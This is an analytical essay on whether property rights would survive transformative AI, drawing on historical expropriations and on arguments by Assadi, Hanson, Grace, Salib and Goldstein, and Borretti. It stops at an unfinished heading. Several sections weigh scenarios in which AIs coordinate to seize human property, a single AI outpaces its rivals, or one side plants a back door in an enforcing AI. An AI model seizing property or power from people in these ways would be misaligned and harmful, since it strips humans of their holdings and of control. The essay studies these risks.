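# Property rights through industrialisation and revolution, and what the record implies for ownership after transformative AI

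## What can happen to property in an upheaval

A property right is a claim, enforced by some authority, to use a thing, exclude others from it, draw income from it or sell it. People who study AI disagree about how well such claims would survive transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing nearly all human work. Much of their disagreement is about history. Some owners came through past upheavals richer and others lost everything, and each side tends to cite the cases that support its view.

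Take a single share in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that the price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion. Suppose a buyer holds on to her share, and machines come to do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. What will the share bring her? Possibly a fortune, since she owns a sliver of the machinery that does the work. But OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, has warned its own investors that nobody can be sure what money will be for once AI reaches human level, according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*

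### A bundle of claims, and someone to enforce it

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. For a tangible thing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) lists a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in and a power to transfer the whole to someone else. Some theorists prefer to describe ownership as a direct relation between a person and a thing. The bundle is more useful for working out what an owner can lose, because a state can remove one right and leave the rest. John Stuart Mill thought private property did not include children's inheritance from a parent who left no will. A government that agreed with him could end such inheritance without taking any rights from living owners.

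Title, the legal record that names the owner, is easier to separate from control and income in a share than in a house. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) describes two special Anthropic shares that carry control of the company but no claim on its economic value. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board. The other carries 50.1% of the votes and belongs to a company of the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) adds that there will be no dividends. The woman with the $83 share therefore has title but almost no control, and she can get income from the share only by selling it to someone else who believes in the claim.

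On a strict view, a share is not property because it is not a physical thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives a broader concept of property that covers any right one person can transfer to another, and the argument about AI depends on this broader concept. Customary rights, unlike shares, are rights to use something, such as common land for grazing, that rest on long practice rather than a written title, so a villager could depend on one all her life and have no document to show a court.

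All of these claims need an enforcer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, if workers occupy a steel factory, the owner can call the police instead of fighting the workers or paying for the eviction herself. Claassen's *Property and Political Power* draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters to describe how the very rich came to rely on this protection. Where they ruled directly, they hired armed men to guard their wealth. Under a democratic state they disarmed, and the state now guards everyone's property, largely at the expense of upper-middle-class taxpayers. This arrangement benefits the rich while it lasts, but it leaves them with no force of their own to fall back on if the state stops protecting their property or a new group takes control of the state.

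If machines do nearly all work, they will also do most of the policing, and whoever directs them will decide which property claims are enforced. In the LessWrong discussion of *On owning galaxies*, one commenter accepts that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, and that an AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth. But the commenter also thinks there is a strong chance of an AI that simply follows its maker's specification, and considers the survival of property one possible scenario among many.

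### Ways of losing property

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or other power without the owner's consent, with or without payment. It is the loss people think of first, but it is only one of the things that can happen to property in an upheaval.

| Way of losing | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure without payment | A state or other power takes the thing and pays nothing | The Bolsheviks took Russian landlords' estates in 1917 |
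| Forced sale | The taker pays, but the owner cannot refuse | A city buys a house that stands in the way of a road |
| Abolition of a kind of right | The law stops recognising a whole type of claim, whoever holds it | The United States ended slavery in 1865, which voided every claim to own a person |
| Taxation | The owner keeps title and the state takes part of the income or value | A wealth tax of 3% a year falls on shares that return 2% |
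| Inflation | The owner keeps a claim to a fixed sum that buys less and less | A German bond for 1,000 marks, worth some $240 in 1914, would not buy a loaf of bread in late 1923 |
| Dilution | The owner keeps everything, but new wealth goes mostly to others | A family keeps its acres while factories multiply the nation's wealth |

Because taxation, inflation and dilution leave legal title in place, a person can lose nearly everything to them without appearing in a history of expropriation.

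In a forced sale, the dispute is over the price. The United States Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property and, as Porcaro notes, puts no other limit on what the government may seize. In his example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still run the company. At Anthropic, the government might take only the two controlling shares. Porcaro thinks a court would value them above zero, since control is worth something, but perhaps far below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. He also thinks courts might be sceptical of such a seizure and that nobody is likely to try it soon. If it did happen, the woman with the $83 share would keep her share, but the government would decide what the company does and whether she ever receives any money from it.

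A blunter proposal, from the journalist Ackerman (2026) in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, is to take the AI companies from their owners and give the owners "$20 and bus fare". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks that stood out in Anthropic's prospectus.

Whether a tax breaches property rights depends partly on definition. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, calls a wealth tax the central "nice" case of not respecting private property, while many lawyers would call it an ordinary condition of ownership. The rate matters more than how the tax is classified. An owner who pays 3% a year on shares that return 2% still has about 60% of her holding after fifty years. If the tax is 10% a year, she has less than 2%.

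Dilution is the fall in an owner's share of total wealth when new wealth goes mostly to others, even though nobody takes anything from her. If her wealth grows at a rate *g* each year and total wealth at *G*, then after *t* years her share is its starting value multiplied by ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *G*))^*t*. With *g* at 5% and *G* at 30%, she is 63% richer after ten years, but her share has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. She may not mind if she wants bread and medicine and these get cheaper, but she will mind if she wants a house by the sea or a say in politics, because she has to bid against everyone else for those.

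*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses the landed aristocracy, a small class that owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution, as its historical model for this kind of loss. The process can also occur between humans. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel describe large fortunes outgrowing small ones.

### The institution, the class and the person

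Whether property will survive an upheaval can mean at least three things: whether private property survives as an institution, whether a class of owners keeps its holdings, or whether one person does. The answers can differ. In August 1789 the French National Assembly decreed an end to manorial courts and other feudal rights that lords held as property. The revolution also set out to give citizens absolute property rights, according to the historian Rafe Blaufarb's account in Claassen. Private property therefore grew stronger as an institution even though the lords lost holdings as a class. A single owner can also be ruined while her class prospers, for example if she buys shares in a railway that fails.

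Much of the argument over AI conflates these questions. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who is talking about the institution of property when he compares a human property claim against a superintelligence to a crayon note waved at the sea. Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saying that ownership has not been robust to changes of this size: "It certainly hasn't been historically!" There is plenty of evidence for Habryka's claim about particular classes of owners, but a good deal less about the institution, since private property has outlived most of the upheavals that ruined its holders and has come back in countries that once abolished it.

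Mowshowitz argues that if the law lets AIs own things, they will end up with all the capital even if everyone keeps respecting human property. Property rights would survive, but humans' share of ownership would shrink to almost nothing. He also expects that AIs might at some point agree to seize what humans have left while respecting one another's holdings. *Give AIs a stake in the future* rests humanity's entire stake on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights. That survival looks necessary for human owners, but on Mowshowitz's argument it is not enough.

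### Why an enforcer keeps its word

Some governments respect property out of habit or principle. When a government is tempted to seize it, the owner's safety depends on what the government would lose by doing so.

Leverage is what owners can withhold or threaten if someone takes their property, such as labour, skill, votes, arms or foreign support. Porcaro mentions that if the government seized Anthropic, its engineers could flee. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as Nolan quotes it, that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. The more of this work the models do, the less the government would lose if the engineers left.

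A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt the one who made it. Suppose a ruler could seize estates worth 100, but doing so would frighten investors and lose him 10 a year in taxes forever. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, those lost taxes are worth 10/0.05, or 200, so he leaves the estates alone. If he is in a war he may lose and therefore discounts at 20%, the same taxes are worth only 50, so he seizes the estates. Even at 5%, he would seize them if investors hardly reacted and he lost only 2 a year, which is worth 40. Promises to owners therefore tend to fail when rulers are desperate or when seizing property would barely affect the economy.

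The cost of seizure is wider than the ruler's loss. It is the share of total wealth destroyed when a seizure makes others work, invest or trade less. This cost can change over the life of an investment. A state that wants oil needs a foreign company's money and skill before anyone drills. Afterwards, the company cannot move the wells, and local engineers know how to run them. Host states tend to rewrite the deal at that stage, once the investor has sunk its money and the state no longer needs its skill. This tendency is called the obsolescing bargain.

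With AI, the security of property depends a good deal on how much economic damage seizure would do. Trammell and Patel defend a wealth tax partly by arguing that robots will work just as hard whatever the tax rate. Mowshowitz replies that the robots might work as hard but towards different ends, because the tax changes the goals of whoever directs them. If Trammell and Patel are right, taxing owners does little economic damage. Seizing their property might then do little damage too, so owners could not rely on it to deter seizure.

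### Why the end of work matters

Most people own little and live on wages. In rich countries, somewhat more than half of national income goes to people for their work, which also gives them much of their bargaining power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets out the argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because cities and literacy made it easier for large groups to strike. Once robots do all the work, a strike threatens nobody. As an extreme remedy, the paper considers giving each citizen some machinery with a kill switch, so that they could shut it off as workers could once withhold their labour.

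Skilled people would also lose bargaining power. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* observes that funders with huge sums now compete for a single star researcher. An AI with the same talent can be copied, so they would not need to compete for it.

Trammell and Ho also argue against pessimism. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and these transfers need not end. This is a fair but partial precedent, because pensioners vote, most of them worked for decades, and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old.

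A rentier lives on income from property and contributes no work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues for giving AIs property rights and allows for a world in which humans are pure rentiers. Everyone in that world would be in the position of the woman with the share. He contrasts it with a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in which people keep a little leverage of the old kind because AIs still have reason to hire them for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

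### Which cases people remember

History has many examples of rentiers and of owners whom nobody needed any longer, so it makes sense to look at how they fared. But the cases that come to mind are a biased sample, because people remember seizures that happened, such as that of the Russian landlords' estates, and rarely hear of ones that were abandoned, for example because a finance minister needed a foreign loan.

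Surviving fortunes mislead in the other direction, by making property look safer than it was. A tourist in England can visit great houses where the same family has lived for three centuries, but won't meet the families that sold theirs. If a hundred families were rich in 1800 and ten of them still are, someone who studies only those ten will find that every fortune lasted, although only one in ten did. Stock markets pose the same problem. Investors like to cite the long American record, but few also count the exchanges of St Petersburg and Shanghai, which revolutions closed.

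The cases are also few, and many of them are not independent. Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia all nationalised their industry in the 1940s, but Soviet power stood behind each of them, so they are closer to one case than five. Peaceful reforms spread by imitation too. Britain paid slaveholders when it abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, and the French and the Dutch had that example when they later paid theirs. Counting seizures and survivals is therefore a very poor way to estimate the odds for shareholders. It is more useful to ask, case by case, what the owners could still withhold and what the people who seized the property lost by doing so.

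## The view that ownership will hold

Most people who expect human owners to keep their property think AIs would lose more than they gained by seizing it, and few are counting on AIs to be kind.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argues that once robots are far more capable than people, humans will have few skills to sell, but they can live well on their savings if the robots respect human property under the same law that keeps the peace among robots. He compares all humans at that point to someone choosing a foreign country to retire to, who looks for company she likes, low prices and protection from thieves, not for how its people answer surveys about their values. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want in future, most chose weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status, and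 Hanson thought they were worrying about the wrong thing.

One reader asked why anybody who could build law-abiding robots would not give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes a similar point, that an AI that truly wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson answers that law is easier. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he says he thinks enforcing contracts in which older generations pay younger ones for their loyalty is safer than trying to prove that an AI and all its descendants will keep good values, and that such contracts have many successful precedents.

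But Hanson's retiree is safe partly because of the retirees who will come after her. If Spain robbed this year's British retirees, few would arrive next year. Robots would not expect more rich humans to arrive, so they would need some other reason to obey the law.

### Fear of being next

Katja Grace, who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, tried to supply that reason in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She argues that even if a majority of powerful robots could loot a weak minority without risk, each looter would then belong to a smaller group that had shown it was willing to rob minorities, and would have to worry about being robbed next. On her account, the number of powerful agents matters more than how far they outclass humans. Three robots with half the world's power could agree on a coup much more easily than several million robots with the same share.

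In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi builds on this fear to propose giving AIs property rights. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He argues that an AI with savings from its wages has something to lose in a revolution. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. Before joining a revolt, it would have to weigh the risk of losing that steady supply.

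Assadi describes secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. In such a game, each player does best by doing what the others do, and a focal point is the choice everyone expects everyone else to make. British drivers keep left for this reason, whether or not they like each other. Owners respect one another's claims because they expect the same in return. A large seizure would weaken that expectation. People and AIs who feared for their property would work and invest less, leaving less to buy, even for robbers who kept everything they took.

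Assadi's main example is Alaska. Excluding federal property, everything in the state is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each person in the other 49 states. Those states have the votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks Alaskans are protected more by the economic disaster that would follow once owners elsewhere saw them lose their property. He cites Russia under War Communism to show how severe that disaster could be.

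Alaskans are not much like the humans of an automated economy, though. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on AXRP, pointed out that Alaskans have guns, and that an American in another state can easily imagine being in their place. An AI that does valuable work may not imagine itself in the place of a human who does none. It could distinguish those who still produce something from those who don't, and feel safe because it is one of the producers.

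Assadi replies that today's AIs will one day be obsolete, and if they have saved their wages they will then be idle owners, just as humans are. A rule that permits robbing idle owners is bad for anyone who expects to become one. This is a good answer, and it fills the gap in Hanson's comparison, because the obsolete AIs are the later retirees whom a robber would frighten off. But it holds only if AI progress continues and older models keep their savings and some power to resist after newer ones arrive.

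Some AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined an economy in which the best models do 60% of the work, weaker models do 40% and humans do nothing. The best models would not fear for themselves. Assadi thought they might still refrain from seizing human property, because the weaker models could respond with a kind of general strike, or at least demand higher wages. Filan countered that the best models could rob the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said a cornered AI might wreck its computers first, which is easier than ruining land. Filan thought that owners of very valuable computers would make them hard to wreck, and the two left the question open.

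### How much a seizure has to destroy

The simple model below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share, the shock destroys a share *d* of the total. The AIs' wealth goes from 1 − *h* to 1 − *d*, so they gain only if *d* is smaller than *h*.

| Humans own (*h*) | Seizure destroys (*d*) | AIs' wealth before, out of 100 | AIs' wealth after | Does seizure pay? |
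|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 70 | Yes |
| 2% | 5% | 98 | 95 | No |

Dilution therefore gives human owners some protection, because the less they own, the less there is to gain by taking it. Assadi, like Mowshowitz, expects AIs to end up with most property in any case. On this model, the most dangerous period comes before that, when humans still own most of the wealth but do little of the work. Seizing their wealth in that period would bring in a great deal, and the loss of their labour would no longer add much to *d*.

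The model treats the AIs as a single owner, which makes Assadi's case look stronger than it is. Suppose instead that one group of AIs owns 20 of the 100 units, the other AIs own 78 and humans own 2. The group takes the human share, and the shock destroys 5% of everybody's wealth. The group then has 22 × 0.95, or 20.9 units, which is more than it started with, while the other AIs have fallen from 78 to 74.1. With these figures, any group that owns less than 38 units gains, because it keeps everything it takes and bears only part of the damage.

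The damage alone will not deter such a group. The other AIs must be willing to punish it, and they have a reason to because they are the ones who lose. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another. Filan had asked him about a case where each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure and one success makes the next easier. If a hundred AIs act independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible and called it "somewhat concerning".

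### Where Assadi expects the argument to fail

Assadi names three conditions under which AIs would have little reason to keep the property system they inherit from humans. One is that a single AI pulls so far ahead that it can defeat all its rivals and supply all its own needs. It would then have no need to keep anyone's confidence by respecting their property.

How likely this is depends largely on whether AI can improve its own software at an accelerating pace. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Because AIs are doing the research, better software also increases research effort. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement arrives faster than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that *r* has recently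 been above 1. But companies were also adding chips and data during that period, which they could not do quickly enough in a sudden takeoff, so he puts the chance of a software explosion at only 5–10%.

He also expects a long period of cooperation because AI skills are so uneven. His evidence is that the best models of late 2025 could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. Such evidence dates quickly, so it is a weak basis for expecting AIs to need human partners for decades.

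AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they could act as one. Property rights exist to solve coordination problems, so agents without such problems could drop property rights. Assadi doubts any agents will coordinate that well. Even perfectly rational bargainers can fail to agree, because they hide what they know or cannot bind their future selves. Showing each other their code might not help AIs much, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one side might plant a back door in it.

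However, AIs could leave humans out without coordinating perfectly, as long as they coordinated much better with each other than with us. Assadi responds by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man might not understand Amazon's legal structures and software even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. He can take part in the simple kinds of trade he does understand, and Assadi thinks it matters that both developed under the same property law.

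The comparison shows that a gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery. It is less informative about who would prevent robbery, because the seller can call police who do not work for Amazon. Once AIs do the policing, a closer comparison would be a beach where companies tied to Amazon run the police and the courts.

The third danger is that AIs settle on "AIs against humans" as the dividing line. Assadi observes that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, let alone extermination, and expects mixed alliances of people and AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights would make the line more obvious, as slavery did in Haiti, where the first ruler after the revolution ordered the killing of the remaining French.

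Grace also argued that if a clean line separates the victims from everyone else, looting them may look like a special case, and the looters need not fear setting a precedent. In the model, a clear boundary makes *d* smaller. She recommended having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one law, to blur the boundary. This danger seems to me the most serious, because a group that is biological, does no work and lives on old titles is about as easy to single out as any group could be.

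Assadi does not claim that property rights would make humans safe. He puts the risk of extinction or something comparable at around 5–10% even if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His historical examples include the Cherokee and the Tasmanians, who were outside the legal system of the people who took their land. This is partly why he wants AIs inside the human legal system early.

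### Why people do not spare pigs

Filan's hardest objection is that people already live alongside weaker animals and take nearly everything from them, including their lives. If fear of setting a precedent restrained the strong, people would have stopped killing pigs in case stronger AIs later treated people the same way, but almost nobody has stopped for that reason.

Assadi replied that humans don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people would happily pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he takes from Grace. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs could trade with them. He also argued that animals do not respect one another's lives, so humans who kill them break no system of mutual restraint. Finally, he said that most people who eat pork have never considered that AIs might one day judge them for it, whereas AIs will know from the start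 that stronger AIs are coming.

The reply about ants explains why there is no trade, but not why precedent fails to protect pigs. The point about mutual restraint also fails, as Filan noticed. On Assadi's theory, the strong hold back because of what someone stronger might do to them, so the conduct of the weak should not matter much. Assadi's last reply is the best, but the evidence counts against it. People who work on AI risk have thought about stronger successors for years, and Filan's impression is that vegetarians are more common among them but still a minority.

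The objection seriously weakens the idea that a general fear of precedent will restrain the strong, but it does less damage to a narrower version of the argument. Pigs have never owned shares or lent money, so slaughtering them does not cause banks to fail or alarm other owners. Humans would enter an automated economy as creditors, landlords and shareholders, with claims that depend on the same markets and courts that AIs used. Cancelling those claims could alarm other holders. If this is right, owners are protected by how closely their claims are tied to everyone else's, and that protection could weaken if AIs built separate markets.

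### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), also want AIs to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their argument relies on what humans can sell. They start from a world in which AIs have no rights and companies can switch them off at will. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

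Salib and Goldstein propose small, enforceable bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. A treaty against attacking would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. In their example, each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and it can keep trading.

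The sum does not discount future gains. They say that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but that holds only if the discount rate is very small. A stream of 3 per round is worth 3 divided by the discount rate, so an AI that discounts each round by more than 0.06% would value even an endless stream at less than 5,000. Bargains whose value grows over time would ease the problem. Even then, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their game, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to trade.

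Salib and Goldstein's case also depends on humans having something worth buying. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers and save its chips for harder work. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme provides no safety if humans have nothing to offer.

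Trade gives AIs a direct reason to want humans around, which is easier to believe in than a fear of precedent. But that reason disappears just when people come to depend wholly on what they own, so it offers little protection to someone who lives entirely on shares and savings. Assadi's argument is meant to cover that later period.

### Rules written by people with a stake

In a comment on *On owning galaxies*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that ownership could last even without AIs fearing each other. He thinks AIs may follow their makers' specifications, much as a good remote employee follows instructions. Company leaders and officials, who are mostly rich and have an interest in the present order, would write those specifications. They would ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely, and the new system of government would grow out of the old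 one, with money still worth something. Events would also move too fast for anyone to organise a revolution.

Other readers doubted that the rules would stay under such safe control. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and argued that the head of an AI company could do the same. Alexander replied that the head of OpenAI could not even stop his safety researchers from quitting and founding competitors. He compared a secret plot to retrain every important model to a hospital chief trying to get the staff to poison patients he disliked. Another reader asked about a company whose staff all agreed to serve the company at everyone else's expense, which seems harder to dismiss.

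Alexander does not predict that today's fortunes will last. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he treats permanent rule by the rich as a narrow possibility, a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty. His earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes several ways great fortunes could shrink even if the state survives. He finds it fairly likely that governments would keep AIs under their control, and that voters would then use the same institutions that kept money valuable to tax immortal, unemployed billionaires heavily enough to even out wealth.

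How much owners keep would also depend on how people choose to design the property rules. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which people receive claims to parts of space and may sell them for assets on Earth, so that the rich end up in control. It points out that nothing forces anyone to make the claims tradable.

### If ownership holds, how unequal it becomes

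In an essay of December 2025, Trammell and Patel work out what would happen if machines could fully replace labour, private property continued, and neither heavy taxes nor disasters such as large wars broke up fortunes. They take no position on whether humans or their property will survive. In a note recommending it, Patel leaves out most of the essay's conditions and says that the heirs of today's most patient AI investors will probably control "all the galaxies", which may be why many readers took the essay as a forecast.

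Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. With robots that need no workers, returns would no longer fall in this way, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the robots.

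Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and estimate well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute nothing to a robot economy. The income Gini might therefore settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

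It would keep rising if some people saved more or invested better. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows at 10% a year and the other at 8%, the first will be about 6.3 times as large as the second after a century, or (1.10/1.08)^100, and about 39 times as large after two. The slower family still becomes much richer, as its fortune grows about 2,200-fold in the first century.

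Trammell and Patel believe that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could stop this, and that countries would struggle to impose one. An investor who wanted to escape a tax could put all her new investment in a country with a lower rate. At a return of 5% a year, it would take her about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the country she was leaving. At 100%, it would take a year. This would give owners leverage for as long as countries competed for capital.

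It would not help them much against a government that had no competitors, or one that could seize capital before it moved. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all capital while AI entrepreneurs go on competing and experimenting. They think this economy could be more efficient, because large pools of capital earn higher returns. In their view, the main reason to keep private ownership would be to spread power. In such an economy *d* could be close to zero.

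## The views that ownership will be seized or will shrink

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (Borretti, 2026) addresses people who hope to stay out of a "permanent underclass" by getting rich before machines take all the jobs, perhaps by joining an AI laboratory for the shares. Borretti thinks they will lose their shares too, and that billionaires will lose theirs. He bases this forecast on the possibility that seizing property would destroy almost nothing, in which case a government would have little reason to leave it alone.

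Pessimists about ownership hold two different views. Borretti and several others think property follows power, so someone will eventually take the holdings of owners who have no power. Other pessimists expect dilution, in which owners keep their holdings but their share of the total shrinks. An owner whose holdings are confiscated may starve, whereas one whose share is only diluted may live in luxury but have no say in anything.

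### A state at war

Borretti assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. He then describes what would follow. In his scenario, by 2036 or earlier, a company is a handful of human executives in charge of an enormous workforce of AIs and robots. He pictures the economy as a pyramid. Machines at the base do all the work. The state at the top has a monopoly on violence and enforces property rights, so it can also redefine them. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders.

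The fear that machines will harm workers is two centuries old. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recalls that the economist David Ricardo dismissed it before Parliament in 1819 but had changed his mind by 1821. Ricardo worried about labourers, whereas Borretti asks why anyone would need the machines' owners.

In his view, the owners contribute nothing. They do not run the companies, because an AI can be chief executive. Old aristocracies supplied the army with officers, but machines can plan and fight wars. When the government wants something done, it can talk to the AIs directly.

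In Borretti's scenario, a war then breaks out and the government wants aircraft and factories. The owners object and send their AIs to court. But the owners have no army, and their wealth consists of claims to part of the profits, which are worth something only while the state honours them. Once the state's survival is at stake, Borretti expects it to arrest the owners and take their assets. The transfer requires only changing some entries in a government database. The AI that runs Raytheon, the arms maker, goes back to building missiles under a board now made up of generals and members of Congress.

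Borretti accepts that states which respect property do better today, and thinks this is because people stop working hard when they expect the state to take what they make. Obedient AIs would keep working after a seizure, much as bees do after the keeper takes their honey. In the comparison of *d* with *h*, *d* would then be about zero, so the state would gain by taking even a small holding.

In Borretti's scenario, the AIs' obedience makes owners unsafe. Assadi's AIs have savings of their own and would be alarmed by a confiscation, but Borretti's own nothing and want nothing. An AI that does whatever the government tells it to protects people against a machine revolt but leaves them more exposed to the government.

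### Objections to the forecast

People without wages cannot buy what the machines make, so the owners' factories seem to be left without customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, reports that Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist who studies AI and jobs, takes scenarios of spiralling deflation very seriously. Borretti thinks the problem is trivial, because the government would tax the machine economy and spend the money on welfare and missiles, and that spending would reach the factories and mines staffed by AIs. Whether or not this works as economics, shareholders play no part in keeping the money moving in this scenario.

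A bigger difficulty is that a state at war can control the factories it needs without owning them. In December 1917 the United States government took over the country's railways to move troops and supplies. It paid the companies a rent based on their earlier profits and returned the lines in 1920. If, as Borretti says, the same AIs do the same jobs before and after a confiscation, the government gains only the owners' dividends and an end to their lawsuits. It could get most of that with a tax and an emergency law.

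Borretti could answer that the government of 1917 expected to need private investors again after the war. That is probably right, and it makes his argument depend more on what happens after a war than on the war itself. A war gives the government a reason to take control of property, but whether the government ever gives it back depends on whether it still needs the owners.

Borretti also says little about whom the AIs would obey. People in a government disagree, and some of them would be acting illegally if they seized companies without paying. If AIs follow their makers' specifications, as Scott Alexander expects, and those specifications require them to respect the law, the AI at Raytheon might refuse to recognise its new board until a court had ruled. This would protect owners only while nobody in power could rewrite the law or the specification.

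He concedes that an economy in which people and AIs both had productive work might outperform one run by AIs alone, because of comparative advantage. If so, the government would still need some people's effort and would have to consider the risk of frightening them. He says he would like somebody to argue rigorously that this is the likely outcome.

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI policy writer Séb Krier warns that forecasts of this kind depend on a series of assumptions, any one of which could change the result. Borretti's route to confiscation needs at least five: AIs must do all the work, they must obey the government, a war must threaten the state's existence, the owners must lack the influence to protect themselves, and the government must prefer taking their titles to using emergency powers. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the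 chance of all five is about a third. Seizure could also happen in other ways, such as in peacetime after an election, so its overall probability may be higher.

### Whether the rich control the state

Borretti says he disagrees with people who think owners are safe mainly over the fourth of those assumptions, that the rich have little political power. He points out that states do not let companies own nuclear weapons or fighter jets, and he expects states to be as strict about autonomous weapons. He also does not think the jobless would rise up to defend billionaires, whom he says they already hate.

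*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the state acts for the owners of capital. In its model, workers are more likely to revolt as the gap between capital and labour widens. Each firm automates for its own profit, but together the firms raise capital's share of income, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed. The state can respond by limiting automation, paying workers through the tax system or repressing them.

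The state in the model prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. Repression allows more automation, and as capital accumulates, further automation brings further repression. If the model starts with a democracy, the growth of capital gives the owners a reason to support a coup. In this model, the owners are the danger to everyone else, and they lose their property only if the workers win.

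The model assumes that owners control the state, which Borretti denies, so it cannot settle the argument with him. It does show why owners might try hard to gain control of the state while they still have influence. Even a successful coup might not keep them safe for long, because somebody would have to command the machines used for repression. The owners would then depend on that person's goodwill, much as rich people who gave up their private armies came to depend on the state.

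Borretti doubts that officials would enjoy the confiscated property for long either. Human commanders need sleep, know a fraction of what the AIs know and slow every decision down. A superhuman AI could organise a counter-attack before a rival's leaders were awake, so war would favour governments that left fewer and fewer decisions to humans. He grants that democracies have outcompeted autocracies, but only in contests among humans. He thinks democracy would not make up for a large gap in ability, just as a democracy of dolphins would lose to a human dictatorship.

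He complains that the people building AI already talk as if they were delivering humanity's eulogy. His example is Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired to work on policy and who compared the present to the swelling of a star before it dies. But Ball first said that he did not necessarily believe humans were about to be eclipsed, so the example is weak support for the complaint.

### Property against a stronger AI

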